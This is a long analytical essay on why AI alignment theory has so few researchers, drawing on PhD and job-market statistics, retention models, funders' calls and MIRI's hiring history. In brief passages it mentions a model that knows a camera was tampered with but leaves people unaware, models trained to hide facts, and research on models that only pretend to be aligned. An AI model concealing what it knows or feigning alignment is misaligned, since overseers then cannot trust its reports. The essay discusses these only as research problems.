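Wentworth's main example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. Suppose a model guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the model may know the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong. Wentworth imagines a newcomer, Carol, who notices that such tampering can make a failure undetectable, which leaves her without a reliable way to test a solution or a trustworthy signal for training the model. She briefly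 wonders whether a method could work without accurate sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem.

According to Wentworth, physicists who understand such a problem tend to see at once how to start on it. He said the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, a researcher in a temporary post after a doctorate. The skill matters more than the degree, and he himself has only an undergraduate degree. He blamed the shortage of people with this skill on the field's recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. These clubs mostly attract ordinary science undergraduates. He had tried to train people to the necessary level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

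In the comments, Wentworth explained that the years are mainly for learning the large stock of applied mathematics that a physicist knows, though intelligence also matters. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there. He also thought that a student who stayed motivated could learn most of this mathematics through self-study. These additions make the claim more plausible, and also less discouraging, because plenty of people complete several years of broad technical study.

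The evidence for it is mostly his own experience. He pointed to the many people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who were making progress on problems he considers central. But the attendees had already chosen this kind of work, so their progress doesn't show how a typical physicist would do. Nobody in the discussion compared physicists with other people working on the same problem.

A later reviewer of the post said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS. The 2024 survey of MATS alumni gives this some support, since about 60% of respondents had a degree above a bachelor's. Wentworth could reply that a master's degree isn't enough, and that he doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives the same general skill as one in physics. So the correction weakens his description of the newcomers more than his claim about the technical level they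 need. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls avoidance is a sensible decision to work where progress is possible.

A commenter doubted that the hard parts of alignment are hard in the way that physics is. They thought the work takes creativity, independent judgement and, above all, a willingness to stay confused for years with nothing to publish. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up several times. The commenter advised against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress. Another reader pointed out that the examples were all successes. Many more obsessive people may have spent ten years on a mistake and been forgotten, so persistence could be a poor way to choose people for this work even if the work requires it.

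A third commenter had met extremely clever people who were probably very good at solving hard problems but had never thought much about which solutions would help. If that is common, a physics department is a good place to find technical skill but only slightly better than other places for finding good theorists.

### How many people have the mathematics

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate at an American university. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* gives these totals for the academic year 2023–24:

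| Field | Doctorates |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 921 |
| Applied mathematics | 442 |
| Statistics | 641 |
| Physics | 1,932 |
| Philosophy | 438 |
| Computer science | 1,772 |
| Artificial intelligence | 295 |
| Data mining and machine learning | 220 |

The physics figure includes 118 doctorates in theoretical and mathematical physics. Mathematics, statistics and physics together produced 3,936 new PhDs, nearly eight times as many as the two fields with AI or machine learning in their names, although many of the computer science PhDs presumably also worked on AI.

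Theoretical alignment work employed between 22 and 65 people worldwide in 2025, depending on how broadly one counts. Even the higher figure would have doubled if one in 60 of that year's new American mathematicians, statisticians and physicists had joined the field.

The pool isn't small by Wentworth's stricter standard either. In NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, at least 63% of new PhDs in every broad field of science had a job or postdoc lined up. Of those in the physical sciences who were staying in the US, more than half were going to a postdoc. If new physics PhDs follow the same pattern, at least 600 become postdocs each year.

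Universities have permanent jobs for only some of these people. Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*, describe academic hiring with a rule much like the one for alignment teams, with vacancies in place of funded posts:

vacancies = share of faculty who leave each year × number of faculty

In physics, for example, the American Institute of Physics' *The State of the Academic Workforce in Physics and Astronomy, 2000-2024* (2025) estimated that departments had 10,160 faculty members and lost 425 in 2022–23, or about 4%. Replacing them would create about one vacancy for every four or five new PhDs. Departments hired 611 people in 2023–24, but more than half of new hires had finished their doctorates over five years earlier, so new PhDs also compete with people from several earlier years.

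In simulations by Babasola and colleagues, awarding more degrees did not increase the number of faculty in proportion. Most of the extra graduates accumulated in postdoc positions. The researchers chose several of the model's settings instead of estimating them from hiring records, so the model illustrates how a backlog forms but does not measure the real one.

Vacancy counts for mathematics are older. The American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical and Statistical Sciences Annual Survey* (2022) estimated that in 2018–19 departments were recruiting for 794 tenure-track mathematics posts, which can lead to a permanent job, and 884 other posts.

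Among new PhDs in mathematics and statistics who took a US job other than a postdoc, the share going to universities and colleges fell from 73% in 2004 to 39% in 2024. The number of these academic jobs barely changed: NCSES counted 256 in 2004 and 260 in 2024. The share fell because the number of PhDs who took other jobs, or didn't name the type of employer, rose from 94 to 415.

People with general mathematical ability are therefore plentiful compared with the few dozen who work in alignment theory, and many of those with this ability already leave academia. If theorists are scarce, they must need something more specific than a doctorate.

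### What a doctorate leaves out

Most doctoral students in mathematics work on questions that their supervisors and other specialists recognise, and these specialists agree on the definitions and on what would count as an answer. In alignment theory, the definitions are often still missing.

The theorem that a competent agent must have a model of its world depends on what "having a model" means. Richens and colleagues took it to mean that an observer can work out the world's probabilities from the agent's choices. With that definition settled, any mathematician could see what success would look like when Cifuentes set out to extend the theorem. But another theorist might want a definition based on what happens inside the agent, and would prove different theorems. Mathematics can't settle which definition would help people predict a dangerous system.

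Employers often call the ability to make such choices research taste. In its interviews of late 2025, MATS described it as the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. It was perhaps the most important skill employers found lacking, and the hardest to teach. A good doctorate develops some of it. When a commenter asked how to practise solving new problems, given that textbook exercises are designed to have solutions, Wentworth suggested choosing an interesting problem, preferably outside AI, and working on it for a while. Research mathematicians have done this for years, but they lack practice in judging whether a problem matters for alignment.

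This judgement seems to develop slowly. Interviewees told yams and colleagues in 2024 that study and experiments were not enough to make someone a good connector, the type of researcher who creates new agendas. Connectors also need regular arguments with a wide circle of researchers, because they tend to become attached to their first ideas. The people best able to argue with them have little time and often work in places outsiders can't easily enter. A future connector can therefore take up a lot of senior people's time while producing very little. Yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire connectors from outside the field, because the best training for thinking about AI safety is thinking about it for a long time.

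Pure theorists probably have a harder time than connectors. A connector can run an experiment and learn within weeks that an idea is wrong, but there may be no such test for a theory about systems far more capable than today's. Yams and colleagues noted that many connectors also hold theories of this kind, which current evidence cannot correct.

Learning to set problems seems to be the slow part, since mathematicians can start work on somebody else's problem much sooner. Dovetail, for example, expects its fellows to do so within weeks. A team with one good problem-setter could presumably keep several ordinary mathematicians busy, much as an experimental team does with its engineers. But theory groups have often looked for people who can both set and solve problems, and MIRI also wanted a close fit with its way of thinking. These requirements reduce a pool of thousands to a much smaller one,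 though nobody knows how small.

### Judging work before it has results

An employer can learn quite easily whether an applicant is good at mathematics, because other mathematicians can check the applicant's proofs. Kosoy asked for original theorems in the advert for this reason. An employer can learn much less from a list of algebra theorems about whether the applicant will choose well among unclear problems in alignment.

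A few of the people yams and colleagues interviewed thought that a test of general intelligence or programming would identify future connectors. Most thought that the reliable method was a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One suggested that MATS should interview everybody who passed a first screen, and some mentors were already interviewing more than a tenth of their applicants. MATS lists six mentors under theory for winter 2027. If they divided up a single one-hour interview with each of the 687 people who chose the theory track for summer 2026, each mentor would spend nearly three working weeks interviewing.

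References don't save employers much time when assessing candidates. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic recommendations are of little use, because professors praise all their students. A mathematician from another field usually hasn't worked with any of the alignment researchers whose recommendations employers trust.

If an employer can't judge applicants in advance, it can hire several and see who does well, but this takes far longer for theorists than for experimentalists. Suppose 100 people apply and five of them would do important research. A good screening process might pass four of those five and, wrongly, 19 of the other 95, leaving 23 people. If three months is enough to identify the good experimentalists, trying out all 23 takes about six person-years. If a theorist needs two years to show anything, it takes 46 person-years, which is twice the number of people in alignment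 theory by the narrower count. These numbers are invented, and three months may be too short even for experimentalists, but the gap would remain large under most reasonable assumptions.

Few of the organisations that yams and colleagues interviewed wanted another connector. One interviewee complained that there were already many people with big ideas, and that the ideas often weren't good. Most of the organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas, but newcomers need a job to build that record.

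Funders behave similarly. Those who paid independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. If so, a lack of able people was not what kept them from funding more new agendas. Funders can compare a proposal in an established direction with earlier work, which they can't do for a new theory. Yams and colleagues also believed that there were few openings for theory not closely connected to current AI systems.

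One commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that they had left alignment research because funders had said they were desperate for talent, then two years later wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. The commenter proposed funding promising individuals for long enough to do slow work, instead of funding particular projects. That would help people whose research takes years to produce results, but it would also make the initial choice of whom to fund more important, which funders find hard. Another commenter preferred theorists who could either support themselves or show progress as they went.

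Besides finding theorists hard to judge, funders may be cautious because they expect experiments to do more good. A funder could hold that view even if they were able to identify the ten best theorists in the world, so better interviews wouldn't change it.

### Why academics stay where they are

Lack of interest does little to explain why there are so few theorists overall. One round of MATS's theory track drew 687 applicants, about ten times the highest count of working theorists, and yams and colleagues thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors. Many of these applicants may not be good enough. Theory teams would most like to hire established mathematicians and physicists, who have stronger reasons to stay where they are.

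Postdocs need publications to get their next job. If they spend two years on a problem with no agreed formulation, they may have nothing to submit to a journal. Even good results can do little for an academic career if they appear on a forum that hiring committees don't read. An organisation could reduce the risk by helping theorists publish in ordinary journals or conferences, but this would steer them towards problems that reviewers already recognise.

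The share of new PhDs with a definite job or postdoc fell by six percentage points between 2023 and 2024 in both mathematics and the physical sciences, according to NCSES. A tighter academic job market could make some postdocs and new PhDs who can't find a post more willing to try alignment research, while others concentrate even harder on the publications that might keep them in their field.

Tenured professors don't have this problem, but to join a theory group they would have to give up a job for life, perhaps for a one-year grant. Theory groups can therefore expect postdocs to be easier to recruit than professors, although professors would be better supervisors. Professors could also work on alignment without resigning, and for many of them an offer that allows this is probably the only realistic one.

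Some academics may also want colleagues who share their interests. Wentworth recommended that physicists who move into alignment form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage one another to work on the hardest problems. A commenter worried that physicists left to themselves would choose problems because they found them interesting, and might solve alignment far too late.

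More new PhDs in mathematics and statistics have taken jobs outside academia because other employers had jobs to offer them. More than four times as many did so in 2024 as in 2004, according to NCSES figures. Alignment theory has had very few jobs to offer. A secure post with a reasonable salary would probably attract many good applicants, so the shortage of such posts explains the low number of hires better than any special reluctance among mathematicians to leave universities.

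### Philosophers

Philosophers form a smaller pool, with 438 new American PhDs in 2023–24, and they face a difficult job market. *How Many People Applied for Academic Philosophy Jobs in 2024?* (Lassiter, 2025) reports an average of 137.5 applications per job search, based on replies from the people running 72 of the 229 searches surveyed. This average overstates the competition, because the same people apply for many jobs. *Update to 2024 Secondary Cycle Post* (Lassiter, 2024) found about 1.3 new PhDs for every job advertised.

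That ratio leaves out everyone from earlier years who is still looking. It also compares American PhDs with adverts from much of the English-speaking world, so the real competition is worse. Lassiter counted adverts for 206 junior faculty posts and 108 postdocs in the first half of 2024.

Some capable philosophers clearly need work, but not all of them could do agent foundations, because it takes graduate-level mathematics and a philosopher can earn a doctorate in ethics or the history of philosophy without any. NCSES doesn't divide philosophy by specialism. If a tenth of new philosophy PhDs had trained seriously in logic, decision theory or a similar subject, which is only a guess, there would be about 44 a year in the US, still twice the 22 people in the narrower count of alignment theorists.

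Other philosophers could work on conceptual questions that need little mathematics, such as what it would mean for a model to be honest. Employers would find this work even harder to judge, because philosophers may disagree about an argument for decades without either side making an obvious mistake. One commenter on Wentworth's post would look for people with both technical and philosophical training, but admitted that this preference might be as narrow as Wentworth's preference for physicists.

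Universities are also offering philosophers more ways to work on AI. *AI in the philosophy job market* (Lassiter, 2026) found that the share of academic philosophy adverts mentioning AI or a related term rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. About 11% of the adverts counted may not have been about AI, but an error of that size can't explain the rise. Many of these jobs may have little to do with alignment, though they still let philosophers work on AI without leaving the profession.

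Those who leave academia may find it hard to return. *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* (LaCroix, 2026) examines how many publications job applicants have and how many courses they have taught. A philosopher who spends three years at an alignment organisation may return with no new publications or courses taught.

Staying is fairly safe for philosophers who already have a tenure-track post. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Philosophy Departments*, American departments granted tenure to about 130 philosophers a year in the early 2020s and refused nobody, while about 50 left before a decision. Even if all 50 left expecting a refusal, more than 70% of the combined group got tenure. Alignment organisations have a better chance of hiring recent PhDs who haven't found a tenure-track post. These people have the least to lose by moving, but they are the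 hardest for a funder to assess because they have the shortest records.

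## How the supply of skills changes which agendas grow

The people a field hires and keeps later supervise newcomers, review grant applications and choose problems, so a shortage of theorists in one year can affect which agendas exist several years later. The supply of skills affects agendas by influencing who applies and who stays, and by leading teams to change their questions to suit the staff they can get.

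### Who applies

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth described university clubs for effective altruism as the main way into alignment research. A commenter familiar with MATS's figures disagreed, saying that personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, an introductory course, the LessWrong forum, a careers charity and then student groups. Only about a fifth of recent fellows were undergraduates.

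Introductory courses may have more influence on what newcomers choose, because people are unlikely to apply to work on a problem they have never heard of. Another commenter complained that BlueDot, whose courses people usually recommend to beginners, had dropped its module on agent foundations. Three of the five items in BlueDot's short course on why alignment is hard covered training models on human or AI feedback.

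A doctoral student in physics wrote in the same discussion that they wanted to help but knew of no way in except MATS, and feared ending up working on easy problems there. One person agreed and warned that MATS would use up the student's energy and then push them towards a grant application for whatever experiments were in fashion. Another thought a few months among researchers was a good way to learn about the field, and that the student could drop the project afterwards.

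Nearly a third of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 chose the theory track, but theorists hold a far smaller share of the jobs. Most of the gap therefore probably arises after people apply.

### Alice and Bob

Wentworth explains the gap with a story about two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at mid-ranking universities. Each gets a few months in a fellowship or on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in Wentworth's diamond example. She learns why it is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

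Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to hold alignment back. But nobody in the story has to be foolish or dishonest, because funders can easily see whether a project has results and can hardly measure its effect on humanity's survival. Wentworth calls the outcome streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see better. He accepts that this process would favour easy problems even if they happened to be the right ones.

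Some readers recognised their own experience in the post. One had spent months at a time on the hard version of a problem, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Another thought almost all junior researchers chase papers for too long, and said they would have stopped sooner themselves without short grants that required visible progress. A commenter who defended MATS wanted some fellows to have one or two years of funding without reapplying every six months. Commenters on such a post aren't a fair sample, but their accounts suggest that grant length affects who stays.

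### How fast a share can fall

Suppose *s* is the share of newcomers who start in theory, *a* is retention in theory, and *b* is retention in experimental work. Retention here means the share of newcomers still working in the same area after, say, three years. Among the people who stay, the share in theory is:

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose a group of 100 newcomers is half theorists and half experimentalists. If 20% of the theorists and 70% of the experimentalists stay (both rates are invented), 10 theorists and 35 experimentalists remain, and theory's share falls from 50% to 22%.

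Now suppose that each intake has the same mix of theorists and experimentalists as the current staff, perhaps because the staff teach the courses and supervise the projects. If 22% of the newcomers start in theory, theorists make up only 7.5% of those who stay, and 2.3% after one more intake. Each round multiplies the ratio of theorists to experimentalists by *a*/*b*, which is 2/7 here.

The result depends heavily on the copying, and on treating the people kept from the latest intake as the whole staff. Changing one assumption at a time gives these shares:

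| Assumption | After one intake | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each intake copies the people kept from the last | 22% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Half of every intake starts in theory | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Half of each intake copies the people kept, and the other half is evenly split | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| Earlier staff remain, and equal-sized intakes copy everyone | 22% | 14% | 10% |
| As in the first row, but theory keeps 50% of its people | 42% | 34% | 27% |

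Without any copying, theory's share stays at 22% indefinitely. The overall level of retention doesn't affect the share. If theory kept 10% of its people and experimental work kept 35%, every figure in the first row would be the same. The formula also ignores people who switch. If half of the 40 theorists who left theory moved to experimental work, the first intake would leave ten theorists among 65 people, or 15%.

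Nobody seems to have measured *a* and *b* separately. MATS's figure of 75% for alumni still in the field combines all its tracks. For summer 2026, about 2.4 people chose MATS's empirical track for every one who chose theory. McAleese's table lists between eight and 26 other researchers per theorist, depending on how broadly one counts theorists. To turn the first ratio into the second in one step, an empirical applicant would have to be roughly three to 11 times as likely as a theory applicant to get a job and stay in it.

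That gap seems too large for discouragement alone to explain. MATS's admissions don't explain much of it either, since the odds of an offer were similar on both tracks. The number of jobs probably matters more. A theorist who wants to continue but can't find a job lowers *a* just as much as one who gives up, so Alice and somebody whose grant ran out have the same effect in the formula.

Announced attendance at ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth praised, shows no sign of a collapse. In *Announcing ILIAD* (2024), Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel planned for more than 100 researchers over five days, with sessions on topics including singular learning theory and agent foundations. *Announcing*, the notice for the third conference in August 2026, again gave a figure of more than 100. The two groups may not be the same people, and some of them do experiments.

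### How agendas change to fit their staff

An agenda can also shift towards experiments without losing any staff. In a hypothetical example, a small team wants to know how to tell when a model is hiding something. A theorist might start by defining what it means for a model to know a fact. But the team has found two good engineers and no theorist, so it trains models to hide particular facts, tests ways of detecting them, and has a paper within months. The next project builds on the same code, which takes another engineer to maintain, and after three years nobody on the team is working on the definition.

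Wentworth describes something similar in individuals. When his imagined researcher Carol turns from a hard problem to an easier one, she justifies the choice afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier and claim the problem is impossible without it. Or she may say her work is only for near-term AI, which will solve the harder problems itself. He thinks that most often she just doesn't ask whether work on the easier problem is useful, because her friends treat it as useful.

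One commenter doubted that people do this, because the field tends to reward anyone who points out a new difficulty. Another was sure they do, and remembered people openly admitting around 2019 that the real problems were too hard and they had to make a living.

The hypothetical team's choice may be reasonable, because its members know which facts they planted and can check their answers, whereas a theorist's definition might have turned out to be useless. Agendas can also move from experiments to theory, as ARC's did after its early experiments on rare failures. Unlike the hypothetical team, ARC had theorists who could take up the question.

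### Whether the easier problems are the wrong ones

Several critics agreed that researchers move towards tractable problems but thought this was often correct, because a problem's importance has to be weighed against the chance of making progress on it. Suppose Alice has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem worth 100 units in a year, and Bob has one chance in ten of getting a result worth five units. On average, Alice's year is worth 0.1 units and Bob's is worth 0.5, so Bob has chosen better. Alice's choice would be better if Bob's result were worth less than one unit. Wentworth's critics disagree with his belief that most results like Bob's are worth very little.

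One of them called the example of Alice and Bob massively overconfident. Theorists have found ways debate could fail in the worst case, but have not shown that every combination of imperfect methods must fail. People may also give up on experimental approaches too early, stopping at the first apparent obstacle.

Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, once listed 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. A critic who cited this list concluded that most people's views of the problem must be wrong, and that someone who persists may spend years on an irrelevant question. He guessed that such persistence had done about as much harm in alignment as streetlighting. If he is right, it was good for the field that Alice left when she did.

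Wentworth's test for useful work is whether it will still matter once the rest of the problem is solved. When he criticises a project, its researchers often reply that it could be part of a larger solution. He thinks it is hard to make a project fit into a solution whose details are unknown, and that they haven't done the work to achieve this, but he usually ends the discussion before saying so. Another commenter, who largely agreed with him, thought the field would eventually solve the hard problems by working on easy ones, but not before very powerful AI arrived.

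Leo Gao, another commenter, thought Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard, since in many fields most work is weak, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this, but said that in alignment the weak work was also the most popular. The same was once true of AI, where many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone at first noticed the paper by Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve with scale.

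That history shows that a field can make progress while most of its members work on other approaches. It is less reassuring about alignment, because AI researchers could see larger models doing better on tests, while there may be no test that reveals a flawed method for aligning very powerful systems until those systems exist.

Wentworth partly exempted interpretability from his complaint. He didn't count it as ordinary experimental alignment, and although he thought 90% of it was weak, he said it might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. Interpretability is the largest named research area in McAleese's table, so his complaint doesn't apply equally to everything engineers do. Another commenter was more positive, judging that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main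 problem.

### Reactions from the theory conference

Not everyone involved in ILIAD welcomed Wentworth's praise. Kosoy, who spoke at the conference, mostly liked his post but had some misgivings about its tone. She thought any serious approach to alignment needed the broad aims of agent foundations. She also suggested a cause Wentworth had left out: when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all work of that kind was doomed.

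Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the organisers, was flattered by the praise but uncomfortable with how Wentworth used it. He shared some of the concerns about the field and thought mathematical work was neglected and possibly crucial, but he found blanket dismissals silly. He was excited about sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method that splits a model's internal activity into more readable parts, and thought research on debate and other forms of oversight was vitally important. He also thought demonstrations of dangerous behaviour had probably influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays. He expected any successful theory to eventually depend on ordinary experiments, and worried that insulting the people who run them would make theory harder to fund.

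Adam Shai, another speaker, said that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that their ideas work in a concrete experiment or model, partly to convince others and partly because people easily fool themselves with beautiful ideas.

One person who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that experimental work is valuable but asked where one more researcher would do the most good. Since far fewer people work on theory, the answer could still be theory. This is a better argument for hiring theorists than most of Wentworth's because it holds even if Bob isn't wasting his time, but it only works if there is a theory project that another person could usefully join.

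### Better models as the cause

The field could also have become mostly experimental because language models became good enough to experiment on. In that case, experimental work should have grown quickly after the models arrived, both among academics and in companies and safety groups. Theory's share could have fallen even if no theorists left. For example, 15 theorists are 5% of a field of 300 but 2.5% of a field of 600.

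Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Experiments became practical with GPT-3, and most of the recent safety papers at machine-learning conferences have no confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. Whatever effect alignment funders had on Alice and Bob, it can't explain why so many university researchers started writing safety papers. The change also seems fairly recent, since one critic complained in 2023 that many alignment researchers were still doing theory with little connection to real models, though that was only an impression.

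Better models and selective retention can easily work together. Before 2020, Bob would have found fewer experiments that produced results in a few months. Capable models raised *b* by giving him more of these experiments to run, and probably lowered *s* by making experimental work more attractive to newcomers.

### What companies and other funders pay for

A third explanation is that AI companies pay for work they can use. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company meeting two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing to build powerful AI. The other holds views that could, with some effort, justify the race. The executive adopts the second thinker's more convenient views, and an even more convenient version spreads through the company. A reviewer who otherwise disliked Wentworth's post agreed that companies have an incentive to believe alignment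 is easy.

If company money were the main reason some agendas grow more than others, we would expect charities and governments to support a very different mix of agendas. We can partly check this against their published calls for proposals.

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, one of the field's large charitable funders, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It starred eight as favourites, of which seven were experimental, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave and testing whether models only pretend to be aligned. The eighth was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is the problem ARC works on.

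Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence, and new model designs that are easier to understand. The last of these needs a lot of engineering, so the high bar didn't apply only to theory. The list also included theoretical work on why models generalise as they do, though without a star. Typical projects would last six months to two years, which suits Bob better than someone who may have no results for five years.

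The call still treats theory as important. It says that many current safety methods will probably fail on systems far more capable than people, and that replacing them would take fundamental research towards a theory of how models behave. It also warns that its list favours areas its grant evaluators already knew. A funder's evaluators are less likely to include someone from an agenda with few researchers, so a small agenda may find it harder to grow for reasons unrelated to its merits.

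British public funders have leaned more towards theory. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million with contributions from governments, companies, investors and charities. Its organisers deliberately chose areas they believe the safety community underrates. According to Irving (2025), one of the project's main aims is to bring more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theoretical subjects into safety, including people who have never worked on it.

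Complexity theory is the study of how much computation a problem requires. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for proofs of when a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one and when it can't. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training determines what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The institute regards theoretical guarantees as only one part of the case that a system is safe, and its alignment team wants to combine them with other evidence. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund also supports work on preventing harm from models that are already misaligned.

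ARIA, the government research agency, directly funds some of the smallest theory groups. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists active grants to Dovetail, Timaeus and CORAL, Kosoy's group.

Company interests explain at most part of the mix of agendas. Open Philanthropy has no AI product to sell, yet it preferred experiments in 2025, and companies are among the backers of a fund that seeks out theorists. But calls for proposals only show what funders say they want. A list of the grants they refused would be better evidence.

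### Changing one's mind

Some researchers moved to experimental work because they came to believe it was more useful. They would probably give technical reasons for moving, and would probably move even when they could have kept their funding.

Some of the reasons people give are technical. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that agent foundations sometimes assumes unlimited computing power, or a clean boundary between an agent and the world. Neither is true of real models, and the commenter thought the field's worst mistake had been waiting so long to experiment on them. Another replied that mathematicians in every technical field study limiting cases like these, and that agent foundations researchers had worked harder than most to drop the assumption of a clean boundary. A third person, usually critical of agent foundations, would still fund Wentworth's agenda, because experiments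 on current models seemed to support the idea that different minds form similar concepts.

In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a commenter accepted that moving to more concrete problems made sense for Kwa if early conceptual work hadn't seemed useful to him, but still wanted the field to invest in that work. Both positions are reasonable, because one person can be right to leave an agenda that deserves more people.

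These stated reasons aren't enough to show how often researchers really changed their minds. Carol would also give a technical reason for leaving a hard problem, and believe it. Cases like hers would be easier to distinguish from real changes of mind if theorists had secure funding. If theorists with several years' salary still moved to experiments, a lack of money would be a poor explanation, though they might have moved because they were discouraged.

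The British grants may provide some evidence of this kind, since they pay for theory at a time when experiments are easier to run than ever. If the mathematicians they bring in stay in theory and find more work after the grants end, the earlier shortage was probably a shortage of jobs. If the mathematicians want to stay but nobody else will pay them, *a* will remain low no matter how many the grants recruit.

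## MIRI's recruitment of mathematicians and engineers

MIRI has the longest record of hiring people for alignment theory. From 2013 it looked mainly for mathematicians. At the end of 2017 it began a drive to hire software engineers as well, and by mid-2024 it had parted ways with its theory team. The obstacles to its hiring changed several times over this period.

MIRI's first research agenda, from 2014, was about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A real machine is smaller than its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other, whereas textbook theories usually place the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. One of MIRI's main results, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI wanted such work to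 clear up basic confusions so that the people who eventually built a safe system could at least state the problem properly. It didn't expect engineers to learn from these results how to build one.

### Workshops for mathematicians

MIRI first looked for researchers by holding short workshops on its open problems. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, first-time attendees gave a median score of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come. MIRI also published a list of courses for would-be researchers. About a dozen people contacted MIRI about it in 2013, and it helped at least one reader, Nate Soares, who later ran the organisation, to catch up quickly. In *Research Updates* (2014), MIRI announced four new researchers, two of them for its mathematical work.

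In 2015 MIRI tried to ease what it called its talent bottleneck. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes six summer workshops and a new summer fellows programme for mathematicians and computer scientists, and reports that two researchers had already signed on. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) named two more, both of whom MIRI had seen do the kind of work it wanted before it hired them. Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a mathematics doctorate, had stood out among the summer fellows. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer with a mathematics degree, had attended the earliest workshops and was the lead author of a paper on cooperation between programs.

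The workshops also brought a small group of people back together. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 13 participants at a three-day meeting in November 2016, most of whom had attended before. Six already worked at MIRI, and at least two of the other seven were MIRI researchers by 2018.

After about five years of this, MIRI had roughly 11 research staff, judging by the totals it gave later. It had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 and stop there. Retention was also a difficulty, as more researchers left in 2017 than MIRI had budgeted for. MIRI was fairly satisfied with the team's work. Its *2015 in Review* (2016) reports that progress met expectations in every area but three, two of which went better than expected.

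### A sceptical funder

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. It had trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's work and wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other safety research.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. First, it had made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Second, an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, and nobody of similar standing had been so enthusiastic before. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its technical advisers' views, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

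One expert's opinion therefore strongly influenced a $3.75 million grant, and a different reviewer might have led to a different decision. But the funder's doubts didn't leave MIRI short of money for long, and by the end of 2017 it could afford to grow quickly if it found suitable people.

### The call for engineers

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten new research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. It wanted to try out new ideas in code, and it expected engineers to be easier to find because they could implement other people's experiments, whereas a pure researcher had to be productive with very little guidance. The first two engineers it announced were fairly similar to its usual recruits. Jesse Liptrap had worked at Google for four years but held a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search company, had attended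 the first summer fellows programme.

Nate Soares (2018) explained the change more fully a year later. Until then, he wrote, MIRI had known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician. Now it could also use excellent engineers from many backgrounds, and it could accept a fairly close fit in research taste instead of an extremely close one. Applicants had to be as good as a top Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

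The new work still had theoretical aims. MIRI hoped to find an alternative to the way neural networks learn, one that people could understand and direct from the start. Its engineers built software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic. They were not mainly experimenting on the neural networks that AI companies were training.

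MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private, partly because it feared they might help people build more powerful AI. Soares expected this to make recruiting harder. With less published work to build on, fewer outsiders would try working with MIRI, and both sides would have fewer chances to find out whether they worked well together. Donors would also have less information for judging its work.

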